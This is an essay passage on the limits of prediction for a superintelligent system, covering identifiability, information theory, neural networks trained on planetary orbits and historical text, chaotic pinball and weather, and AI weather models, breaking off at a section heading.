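A law is identifiable from data of a given kind if enough of those data would single it out from its rivals. Let $P_\theta$ stand for the probabilities that a hypothesis $\theta$ gives to every possible set of readings. If two hypotheses have

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$$

then no quantity of readings can separate them. Young's hidden switch was a case of this kind, because the coin in the first room behaved the same way whichever position the switch was in.

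An apple falling near the surface of a planet with mass $M$ and radius $R$ accelerates at $GM/R^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. On a planet with four times the Earth's mass and twice its radius, apples would fall exactly as they do here. A system could therefore time a billion falling apples without learning either the mass or the radius. Cavendish's experiment provided a different kind of data by measuring the attraction between two lead balls. Surveyors already knew the Earth's radius, so physicists could then calculate the Earth's mass.

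A silent video doesn't even reveal the acceleration, because a large object far away can look the same as a small one nearby. A quarter-size model of a building collapses in half the time that the real building would take, so film-makers play the footage at half speed to make it look full size. A system that didn't know its camera's frame rate would face the same ambiguity. Grass or raindrops might help it judge the scale, but only if it had learned their size from some other source.

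This problem is different from Duhem's. He was concerned with which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Here, every rival theory succeeds.

Some laws that could be identified in principle are out of reach in practice. Gravity does pull the two apples together, but only by a few billionths of a pixel. If each video located an apple to within a tenth of a pixel, and the errors were purely random, a system would need roughly $10^{15}$ videos to detect the drift. The errors wouldn't be purely random, however, because the apples also disturb the air between them. titotal notes that this could pull them together slightly, which would look the same as gravity. More videos of the same kind wouldn't remove that systematic error, but removing the air would.

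Physicists face a similar problem with quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. Science 2.0 points out that they have detailed candidates, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment that favours one of them. A superintelligent system might find a new candidate, or notice that existing measurements rule one out. If the leading candidates predicted the same result for every measurement made so far, the system could rank them by simplicity, as Solomonoff induction does, but it would need a new measurement to check the ranking.

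### Can processing add information?

People sometimes hope that better analysis could make up for missing data. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets a limit on this. The mutual information between two things, written $I(X;Y)$, is the number of bits by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other, on average. Suppose that $X$ is the state of the world, $Y$ is a camera's recording of it, and $Z$ is anything that a system works out from the recording alone. The data-processing inequality states that

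$$I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$$

Anyone who already has $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Z$, because $Z$ came from $Y$. Having both therefore gives exactly as much information about $X$ as having $Y$ alone. Having $Z$ alone can't give more than having both, so it can't give more than having $Y$.

Suppose a sensor reports whether a door is open, the door is open half the time, and the sensor is wrong one time in ten. Each report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the door. No program can get more information about the door from that report alone, but a second sensor with independent errors could provide more.

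Programs that sharpen blurred photographs also obey this rule, though they can seem to break it. Given an unreadable number plate, such a program may produce crisp letters and digits, but the extra detail comes from other plates it saw in training. If the blur has erased the difference between a 3 and an 8, the program can only guess. General knowledge, such as which combinations the authorities issue, can improve the guess, but that knowledge came from earlier data about the world.

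The inequality applies to every reasoner, however intelligent, but it doesn't show how close people are to the limit. An encrypted letter can contain complete information about the original message, yet people without the key may learn nothing from it. Yudkowsky points out that a supernova's power output is limited, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it, and he warns against assuming that a limit must be modest just because it exists.

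The inequality means that the frames of the falling apple can support general relativity only if they would have been less likely in a world with different laws. The difference in how the apple would fall is far too small to affect the pixels. Whether the light and texture provide such support depends on which other worlds are possible and how likely each is, and this is where Yudkowsky's defenders and critics disagree.

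### Networks trained on planetary orbits

Researchers have begun to test whether real AI systems find physical laws in data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the network's predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is a perfect score.)

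The researchers then tested whether the network had learned about gravity or only about the shapes of orbits. They trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet so that it would predict the force elsewhere. Its predictions for our solar system were poor. They repeated the exercise on a larger scale and searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

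This test is harder than it looks because the force depends on the planet's mass, but the orbit barely does. The sun pulls harder on a heavier planet, but a heavier planet is also harder to move. The orbits therefore contained little information about one of the quantities the network needed. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas left out distance, even though the network was given the positions of the planet and the sun.

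Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves. The network had apparently kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost much of the rest.

In a 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. After training, it had only a rough map of which positions were close together, so it couldn't calculate distances accurately.

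Liu's team used a simpler simulation and gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own prediction errors. The network then predicted orbits well, but what it learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

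The first network resembles Johannes Kepler's account, which described orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Isaac Newton's, which explained them with a force. The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions because errors in single positions affected it less. Both accounts give the same orbits for one planet going round a fixed sun, so the data didn't favor Newton's. They would predict different paths for a comet passing close to Jupiter, because the comet's path isn't a simple ellipse.

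The researchers chose two positions because they knew Newton's laws require only two, and they also knew to look for a force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network never produces an equation. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it. People supplied part of the answer in each success. None of these networks comes close to Solomonoff induction, so their failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligent system would find in the same data.

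### Models that have never heard of relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test, in which developers would train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). Hassabis expects a system to pass within the next decade. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes assessing AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

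The test gives a model far more to work with than a webcam would. By 1911 physicists knew about Mercury's orbit and special relativity, and Einstein had already published his argument that gravity should bend light. Passing would show that a model could combine existing evidence and ideas as Einstein did, but not that it could manage without the evidence.

Several groups have built models from old texts. The largest described here, talkie, has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. According to *Introducing talkie*, its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from English texts written before 1931. Researchers can't use it for Hassabis's test because general relativity was already famous by 1931, but the programmer Simon Willison notes that the talkie report raises Hassabis's question as a research aim. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo,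 Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about seven billion parameters on 54 billion tokens. *GPT-1905* has about three billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens, and its training texts end just before special relativity.

One project has tried to get a language model trained on text from before 1900 to reason beyond the physics of that time. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how its developers trained the model on 22 billion tokens of this text, and then on physics texts. Next, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the developers' physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

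The task is much easier than Einstein's because the developers know modern physics and chose which observations to show the model. A physicist in 1900 had to decide which of many unexplained results were errors or minor puzzles and which meant that the theory was wrong. The model only had to explain a failure in its physics that its trainers had already pointed out.

Even a complete success would be hard to interpret, because modern knowledge can leak into the training data. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that page-scanning programs that rely on recent AI models can insert modern facts into old texts, so talkie's developers used older software. It also reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work reliably. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because a model trained on a small fraction of the trillions of tokens used for today's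 leading models may fail from weak reasoning, whatever its texts contain.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with the assumptions itself. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out his argument. AI systems usually learn by reducing the errors in their predictions, and in 1911 Newton's theory had hardly any errors to reduce. The known exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by supposing that a hidden planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Zahavy expects that a machine would have done the same.

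Vulcan was a sensible guess, since astronomers had discovered Neptune in 1846 from its effects on the orbit of Uranus. But a system that compared whole theories would have had a reason to look further. A hidden planet of unknown mass and distance could have turned Mercury's orbit by many different amounts. If any amount up to 500 arcseconds a century was equally likely, the chance of a result within one arcsecond of 43 was about 0.4 percent. General relativity gives 43 with nothing to adjust, so the observation favours it over a hidden planet by about 250 to 1. Astronomers had also searched for Vulcan repeatedly without confirming a sighting. Zahavy's argument is plausible for systems that only reduce their errors, but it doesn't apply to an ideal reasoner, which would also weigh how well each theory explained the remaining errors.

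Current models are strong at the part of physics that needs no new data. Omni's *Först matematiken* reports that one model solved 49 of 50 advanced physics problems and exposed mistakes in the experts' calculations. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a study in which researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics tests had marked wrong. Only 12 contained a physics error by the model. Most of the others were marked wrong because of flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. The study covered only written problems with answers that people could check, and John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, says it is unclear whether AI can carry out research from start to finish.

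The News International reports that Logan Wright's team at Yale lets Anthropic's model Claude fire laser pulses of different shapes at a rubidium atom and record the results. Unlike a system that has only three frames of a falling apple, Claude can respond to an ambiguous result by trying a different pulse.

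## How far ahead can chaotic systems be predicted?

If a system knows the right laws and can calculate anything that follows from them, it lacks only one of the three capacities of Laplace's demon, exact knowledge of the present state. This gap hardly matters for some forecasts. Clairaut didn't know exactly where Halley's comet had been in 1682, but a small error in its starting position causes only a small error in the predicted date of its return. In forecasts of a pinball's path or a thunderstorm, however, small errors soon grow large.

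### How errors grow

Someone who knows a ship's speed to within 1 kilometre per hour can predict its position to within 10 kilometres for the next ten hours. If they measured the speed ten times as accurately, the forecast would stay within 10 kilometres for a hundred hours.

Forecasts of a chaotic system improve much more slowly. In such a system a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state grows exponentially, so after a time $t$ it has become

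$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \, e^{\lambda t}$$

Mathematicians call $\lambda$ the Lyapunov exponent. It measures how fast errors grow, and the larger it is, the sooner they double. If $\Delta$ is the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast lasts until $\delta(t) = \Delta$, which happens at

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

When $\Delta$ is as large as the system's ordinary fluctuations, $T$ is the prediction horizon. After that time, a forecast is no better than general statistics about the system, such as the average rainfall in July.

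Suppose errors in a chaotic system double every day. A forecast that starts with a tenth of the tolerable error lasts 3.3 days, and each further tenfold improvement in measurement adds another 3.3 days. A forecast for a whole year would have to start with an error about $10^{110}$ times smaller than the tolerable one. Unlimited computing power could keep the calculation from adding errors, but it couldn't shrink the error in the starting state.

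How much this matters depends on $\lambda$. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in their predicted positions take millions of years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

The formula also uses an average growth rate, but Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995) point out in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell* that the average need not be typical, because some starting states are much more predictable than others. To judge how predictable the current state is, weather forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, as Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. The atmosphere is in a predictable state if the forecasts stay close together, but not if they scatter. A superintelligent system could run far more forecasts and would have a good idea of which predictions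 to rely on.

### Pinball

In a piece for AI Impacts, Heninger imagines a simplified pinball table with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres, and the gap $L$ between any two is 5 centimetres. There is no friction, and the ball bounces without losing speed. The player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, side by side and a tiny distance $db$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they meet it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. A path that is off-centre by $b$ meets the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$, so the two angles differ by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$. Bouncing doubles that difference, and the paths leave the disk at an angle of $2\,d\theta$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk,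 the distance between them is at least

$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at $10^{-10}$ metres, roughly the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hit the centre of a disk, the other would miss it.

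Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball. He assumes that the uncertainty relation stops anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This is false for anything as heavy as a pinball. Under the relation, the position and momentum of an 80-gram ball's centre can both be extremely precise at once, and LIGO already detects mirror movements far smaller than an atom.

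Suppose that about a second passes between bounces. The best compromise between errors in position and in velocity then comes from the same formula as the standard quantum limit:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hbar t}{2m}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.05 \times 10^{-34} \times 1}{2 \times 0.08}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-17} \text{ metres}$$

This is about four million times smaller than an atom. Putting it into the horizon formula, with growth of exactly fivefold per bounce, gives the last row of this table.

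| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres (a hair's width) | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 millimetres | 7.6 |
| $10^{-10}$ metres (an atom's width) | 11.9 |
| $2.6 \times 10^{-17}$ metres | 21.3 |

Heninger's premise is wrong by a factor of four million, but correcting it moves the prediction horizon only from about 12 bounces to about 21. In theory, roughly double the 21 could be reached by preparing the ball so that most of the unavoidable uncertainty goes into the kinds of error that bounces shrink, rather than the kinds they stretch. In practice, air molecules would move the ball by much more than $10^{-17}$ metres in a second, and no real disk is a perfect circle.

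A full quantum calculation wouldn't extend the forecast either. Heninger explains that it would treat the ball as a wave that spreads at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. If the wave starts out as wide as an atom, it is centimetres wide after 12 bounces and covers most of the table a bounce or two later. The forecaster can then calculate only the odds of finding the ball in each place.

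There is still plenty of headroom below the ceiling. Someone who places the ball to within a hair's width loses track of it after about three bounces, so a superintelligent system with the best possible equipment could see several times as far. It still couldn't say which disk the ball would hit on its hundredth bounce. (Skilled players of real pinball score mostly by keeping the ball away from places like this.)

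### When smaller errors grow faster

In the pinball game, greater precision always makes it possible to predict somewhat further ahead. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, argued that in some fluids, further improvements in precision eventually add almost no prediction time.

Palmer says that people usually trace this idea, the butterfly effect, to the wrong paper, Lorenz (1963). The three equations in that paper are chaotic in the ordinary sense, so anyone with a small enough starting error can forecast them as far ahead as they like. Lorenz made a stronger claim in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). He proposed that two almost identical states of certain fluids become as different as two randomly chosen states within a fixed time, which forecasters can't extend "by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". His 1972 talk, which asked whether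 a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, drew on this 1969 claim.

Small movements of air change faster than large ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) reports that errors in large-scale weather patterns double in about five days, while errors in structures such as thunderstorms double in only a few minutes. If a gust goes unnoticed, the forecast for a cloud becomes wrong, and that error then spreads to the forecast for the storm around it. Observing smaller gusts delays this, but each further level of detail adds a shorter delay than the one before.

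Palmer gives a simple version of the argument. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that it forecasts storms accurately for seven days, and that engineers then halve the width of the boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale double twice as fast, the change adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half of that, and an infinite number of halvings would give

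$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

The standard theory of turbulence gives a slightly different series. Large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass on their energy at a rate that is the same at every size. For an eddy of size $\ell$ and speed $v$, that rate is about $v^3/\ell$, so $v$ is proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$ and the eddy's turnover time, $\ell/v$, is proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Following Lorenz, the review *Predictability* uses this turnover time as the doubling time for errors of the eddy's size.

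Let $t_L$ be the time for the largest eddies. Eddies half as large take $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63, times as long. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* adds up such times for an error that starts at an arbitrarily small scale and climbs to a large one:

$$T = t_L\left(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{t_L}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,t_L$$

The first ten terms, which cover eddies from 1,000 kilometres across down to about two, make up 99 percent of the total. A superintelligent system that tracked every smaller eddy in the atmosphere would gain only the last one percent. Under the logarithmic formula, each thousandfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time, but in this kind of flow further improvements soon add almost none.

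The series can't continue forever, because the viscosity of air smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) finds, using simplified models of turbulence, that the smallest errors go back to growing at a constant rate. In principle, more precision would then extend the forecast again, but a useful extension would require unattainable precision. If errors at that scale doubled every second, forecasting one more hour would require a starting error $2^{3600}$ times smaller, a number with more than a thousand digits. Quantum uncertainty would stop the improvement long before then.

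### Does the atmosphere behave this way?

Lorenz's limit depends on how much energy the small eddies carry. Slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, give the general rule. If $k$ stands for the fineness of the eddies, so that halving their size doubles $k$, and $E(k)$ is their energy, the time that an error takes to climb to eddies twice as large is

$$t(k) = k^{-3/2}\,E(k)^{-1/2}$$

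When the energy falls off as $k^{-5/3}$, the times shrink as in the series above and have a finite sum. If it falls off as $k^{-3}$ instead, the small eddies have so little energy that they turn over no faster than the large ones, so each halving adds as much time as the last and there is no finite limit to how far ahead the flow can be predicted.

In the real atmosphere, energy seems to fall steeply with decreasing size among large weather systems and more gently among smaller movements. Tsz Yan Leung studied this combination in simplified models of turbulence for a thesis at the University of Reading. The steep part damped the fast growth of small errors so strongly that this growth may show up only in global weather models that resolve details of a few kilometres.

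Lorenz's calculation also had a flaw. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, explain that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for the $k^{-5/3}$ case, which doesn't suit that equation. They still found limited predictability when they used a suitable equation. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) disagrees more strongly, arguing that in two-dimensional flow the interaction of many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

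According to Palmer in 2024, no proof had settled the question for the full equations of fluid motion. Some meteorologists also doubt that a butterfly's flap could affect the weather. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argue that friction between air molecules would damp out such a small disturbance. Palmer replies in the same exchange that their model isn't a proof either, and that recent work suggests large flows may be sensitive even to single molecules.

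Forecasters can mostly ignore this dispute, because their errors span areas much larger than a butterfly. They need to know whether errors a few kilometres across spread quickly to larger scales. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) concludes from simulations and real forecasts that they do, but only intermittently. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest starting errors were at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that large-scale errors often limit forecasts of regional weather. If so, better measurements of ordinary weather systems would still improve forecasts, which haven't yet reached Lorenz's limit.

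### Thirty-three days with hindsight

Most estimates of how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted come from computer experiments. Researchers run a model from two similar starting states and measure how far the runs diverge (Lorenz, 1982). *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) summarises the results. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skilful forecasts at middle latitudes to about 15 days. Experiments with models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds gave limits of about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All these figures depend on the assumption that errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere.

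Vonich and Hakim compared forecasts with real weather instead. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that learned to predict weather from decades of ERA5 records, which combine observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at each time. They started GraphCast from the ERA5 estimate for a day in 2020 and compared its forecast with what happened next. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. After up to a hundred rounds, they extended the forecast period by three days and repeated the process.

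When starting states were fitted to the following 14 days of weather, the error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent for each of 732 starting times. Fitting 61 starting states to 32 days of weather produced forecasts of air pressure patterns that were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal. At 33 days, they were still detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts.

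These are hindcasts, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the next month's weather to find the starting state that predicted it. Similarly, someone who had written down the disks that a ball hit on the pinball table could later calculate a starting position that reproduces the whole list, however long, but that wouldn't help them predict the next ball. Almost all of the 33 days also fall inside the 32-day period that the researchers used for the fit. In the runs fitted to 14 days, errors after day 14 grew about as fast as they do early in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage was gone by about day 30.

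The hindcasts are still informative, though. The starting states contained only about 1.6 percent as many adjustable numbers as the weather they had to match, so the researchers couldn't simply have stored the answer in them. The adjustments were about the size of normal errors in estimates of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and independent evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak.

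Some of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, another neural network, its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can't use all of the adjusted information, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from a better starting state. Vonich and Hakim also considered whether they had found something like an adversarial example, but they think the physically sensible pattern of the adjustments counts against this.

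A real forecaster would need to find the adjustments from observations available on the first day. Vonich and Hakim tried adding the average adjustment to every starting state, which requires no knowledge of how the weather turned out, and it cut errors by only 1 or 2 percent. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on details specific to each day. Better instruments might reveal some of those details, and a superintelligent system might infer others from existing observations, but Vonich and Hakim have no method for finding them in real time. Their result is tentative evidence that large-scale weather may be predictable for longer than two weeks.

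### Why AI weather models miss the butterfly

GraphCast is chaotic, and small differences in its starting state double about every day, but tiny differences don't grow especially fast, which also makes the 33 days hard to interpret. Palmer describes how Tobias Selz and George Craig found the same thing in Pangu-Weather in 2023. They divided the ordinary uncertainty in the starting state by 1,000 and ran forecasts from the slightly different states. The differences grew rapidly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather.

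*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with grid boxes about 31 kilometres wide, and AI models usually learn to predict it in steps of 6 to 24 hours, so most of the small, fast movements in the atmosphere are missing from their training.

To test this explanation, the researchers used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different parts of its data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well and had no butterfly effect. In networks trained on all the data, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the toy atmosphere itself, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

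The extra information made the forecasts worse because a network given the fast variables also has to predict them at every step, and its errors in them soon spread to the slow ones. A network given only the slow variables learns the average effect of the fast ones and avoids this problem. A perfect reasoner could always ignore the extra information, so the result is about how these networks learn and doesn't imply that a superintelligent system should avoid detailed observations.

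Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour version were useful for 9.3 days, while those from the one-hour version were useful for only 2.0 days. But the way tiny errors grew in the one-hour version was much more like their growth in a physics-based model.

Shorter steps also cause trouble because every step adds some error, and a nine-day forecast takes 216 one-hour steps but only nine 24-hour steps. Using a much simpler network, Kieu (2024) found in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* that one big jump to the target date gave better forecasts than many small steps. Accumulated errors could explain some of the fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days, but they less easily explain why two nearly identical starting states separate faster in the one-hour version. Hassanzadeh's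 team does not call this the real butterfly effect, partly because the one-hour version also produces small-scale variation that ERA5 hardly contains.

The team also trained networks to reconstruct past weather from later conditions. One gave useful results up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the matching forecast. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing erase small differences, and reversing them makes every small error grow rapidly. In the toy atmosphere, networks trained on complete data also failed to reconstruct the past. The networks therefore succeeded with real weather because they had learned a smoothed version of the atmosphere. A superintelligent system might use the same method to fill gaps in old weather records, but it wouldn't recover details as fine as the words somebody spoke in 1600.

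Neural networks that forecast the weather don't reproduce the butterfly effect, and researchers disagree about what this implies about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the networks lose little by leaving this effect out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the networks forecast well because they have removed a real source of error growth. Hindcasts can't show which view is right. If a method could find the adjusted starting states in advance and then accurately forecast the weather for a month, that would be strong evidence for Vonich and Hakim's view.

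Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, and their designers train them to get the spread right. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. In all four, uncertainty spread from small scales to large ones over five days, and at the largest scales it grew at a realistic rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models still struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

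The evidence for that last point is thin. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the four models began with as much uncertainty as they could have, so it had no room to grow. The fourth, NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations, started with much less uncertainty, but it did not grow as expected. The study also covers only one starting date, in June 2021. Its results fit what Hassanzadeh and colleagues found but add only a little support.

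The missing effect may not matter much for everyday forecasts, because their starting states already contain large errors at small scales. But it matters a great deal for estimating how far ahead a system with near-perfect instruments could predict. If Lorenz was right, shrinking the starting errors in an AI weather model will make forecasts seem to improve more than they would for the real atmosphere.

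The success of these models shows that people can mistake the limit of a method for a limit of nature. Meteorologists once studied forecasting by analogues, in which they looked for a past day almost identical to today and assumed the weather would develop the same way. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from data alone would need about $10^{30}$ years of records. AI models do it with around 40 years of records because they don't need a near-identical day. They learn general rules and can apply what they learned in one part of the world to another.

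### What people can still predict

The prediction horizon also depends on what someone wants to know. Lorenz's 1969 calculation gave a limit of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Kieu reports that rainfall from storm clouds is predictable for only a day or two, and a tropical cyclone's strength for one to three days after its peak.

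Averages over larger areas and longer periods can be predicted further ahead. *Living with the butterfly effect* finds that a set of forecasts can remain a better guide than the normal range for the time of year well beyond two weeks. Its publisher, ECMWF, reports skilful forecasts up to about 27 days ahead for the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of rain that moves eastwards around the tropics. Forecasters can also predict monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño several months ahead, because the ocean changes more slowly than the air.

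People can often still predict statistics beyond the horizon for predicting a single event. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day in 2050, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Someone who has watched thousands of pinballs can say how long a ball usually stays between the disks. Probabilities can be enough to act on. Palmer describes how aid agencies now send food and medicine before a storm arrives if its forecast probability passes a threshold they chose in advance.

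Sometimes even a system's long-term averages can't be predicted. A shallow lake can stay clear for decades, or it can turn green with algae and stay green. If the outcome depends on a difference too small to measure, a forecaster can give the odds of each state but can't say which state's averages will apply. Observing many similar lakes would make those odds more accurate, but forecasters can't use this method for the Earth because they have only one to observe.

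A chaotic system's statistics also change when conditions do. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that climate scientists want to know how averages and extremes would respond to greenhouse gas levels and land use patterns that nobody has observed. They think learning those responses from observations alone is probably infeasible. A forecaster therefore needs equations that stay accurate under the new conditions, and even a small mistake in the form of those equations could matter more than any error in the starting state.

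## Can a model that is almost right still mislead?

A straight line can't match the path of a thrown ball, however carefully someone chooses the slope, because the path is curved. Frigg and colleagues call this kind of mistake structural model error. The model's equations differ in form from the true ones, so no choice of numbers can correct them.

"Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices" examines the effects of small errors in a model by giving the demon two apprentices, who can both calculate anything instantly. The senior apprentice knows the true laws but has slightly inaccurate observations. The freshman has the same observations and slightly wrong laws. A superintelligent system with very good but imperfect theories would be in the freshman's position.

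### The fish pond

The apprentices try to forecast the fish population of a pond. Let $x_t$ be the population in week $t$ as a share of the most the pond can hold. The freshman uses a well-known chaotic equation, the logistic map:

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

The true law has some extra terms, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4x_t(1-x_t) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\left(x_t - 2x_t^3 + x_t^4\right)$$

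The second equation gives almost the same answer for the following week, though it looks much more complicated. If the freshman predicts a share of $y$, the true share is $y - y(1-y)/50$. The gap is widest when he predicts 0.500, where the true share is 0.495.

Suppose that the pond starts exactly one-tenth full and that the freshman knows this.

| Week | Freshman's prediction | True share |
|---|---|---|
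| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 40.2% | 0.4% |

His forecast is good for a month, but after two months the pond is almost empty when he expected it to be two-fifths full. Errors in the logistic map double every week on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week can grow to about 0.64 by the eighth.

Neither apprentice knows the exact starting population, so each uses a range of possible values. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values close to the true one, ran them through both equations and sorted the results into 32 bins. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The senior's forecast still covered the true population, while the freshman's gave it a very low probability.

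They repeated the test from 2,048 randomly chosen starting points. At eight weeks, the freshman's forecast was in line with the senior's only about a quarter of the time, and almost half of the forecasts were about as bad as the first one. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, summarise the results slightly more mildly, saying that about a third of the forecasts stayed fairly close. In the example that Frigg's team followed for longer, the two forecasts became similar again by weeks 16 to 32, because both had spread out towards the pond's long-run pattern. By then they contained little information, but they were no longer misleading.

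### Why probabilities help only one apprentice

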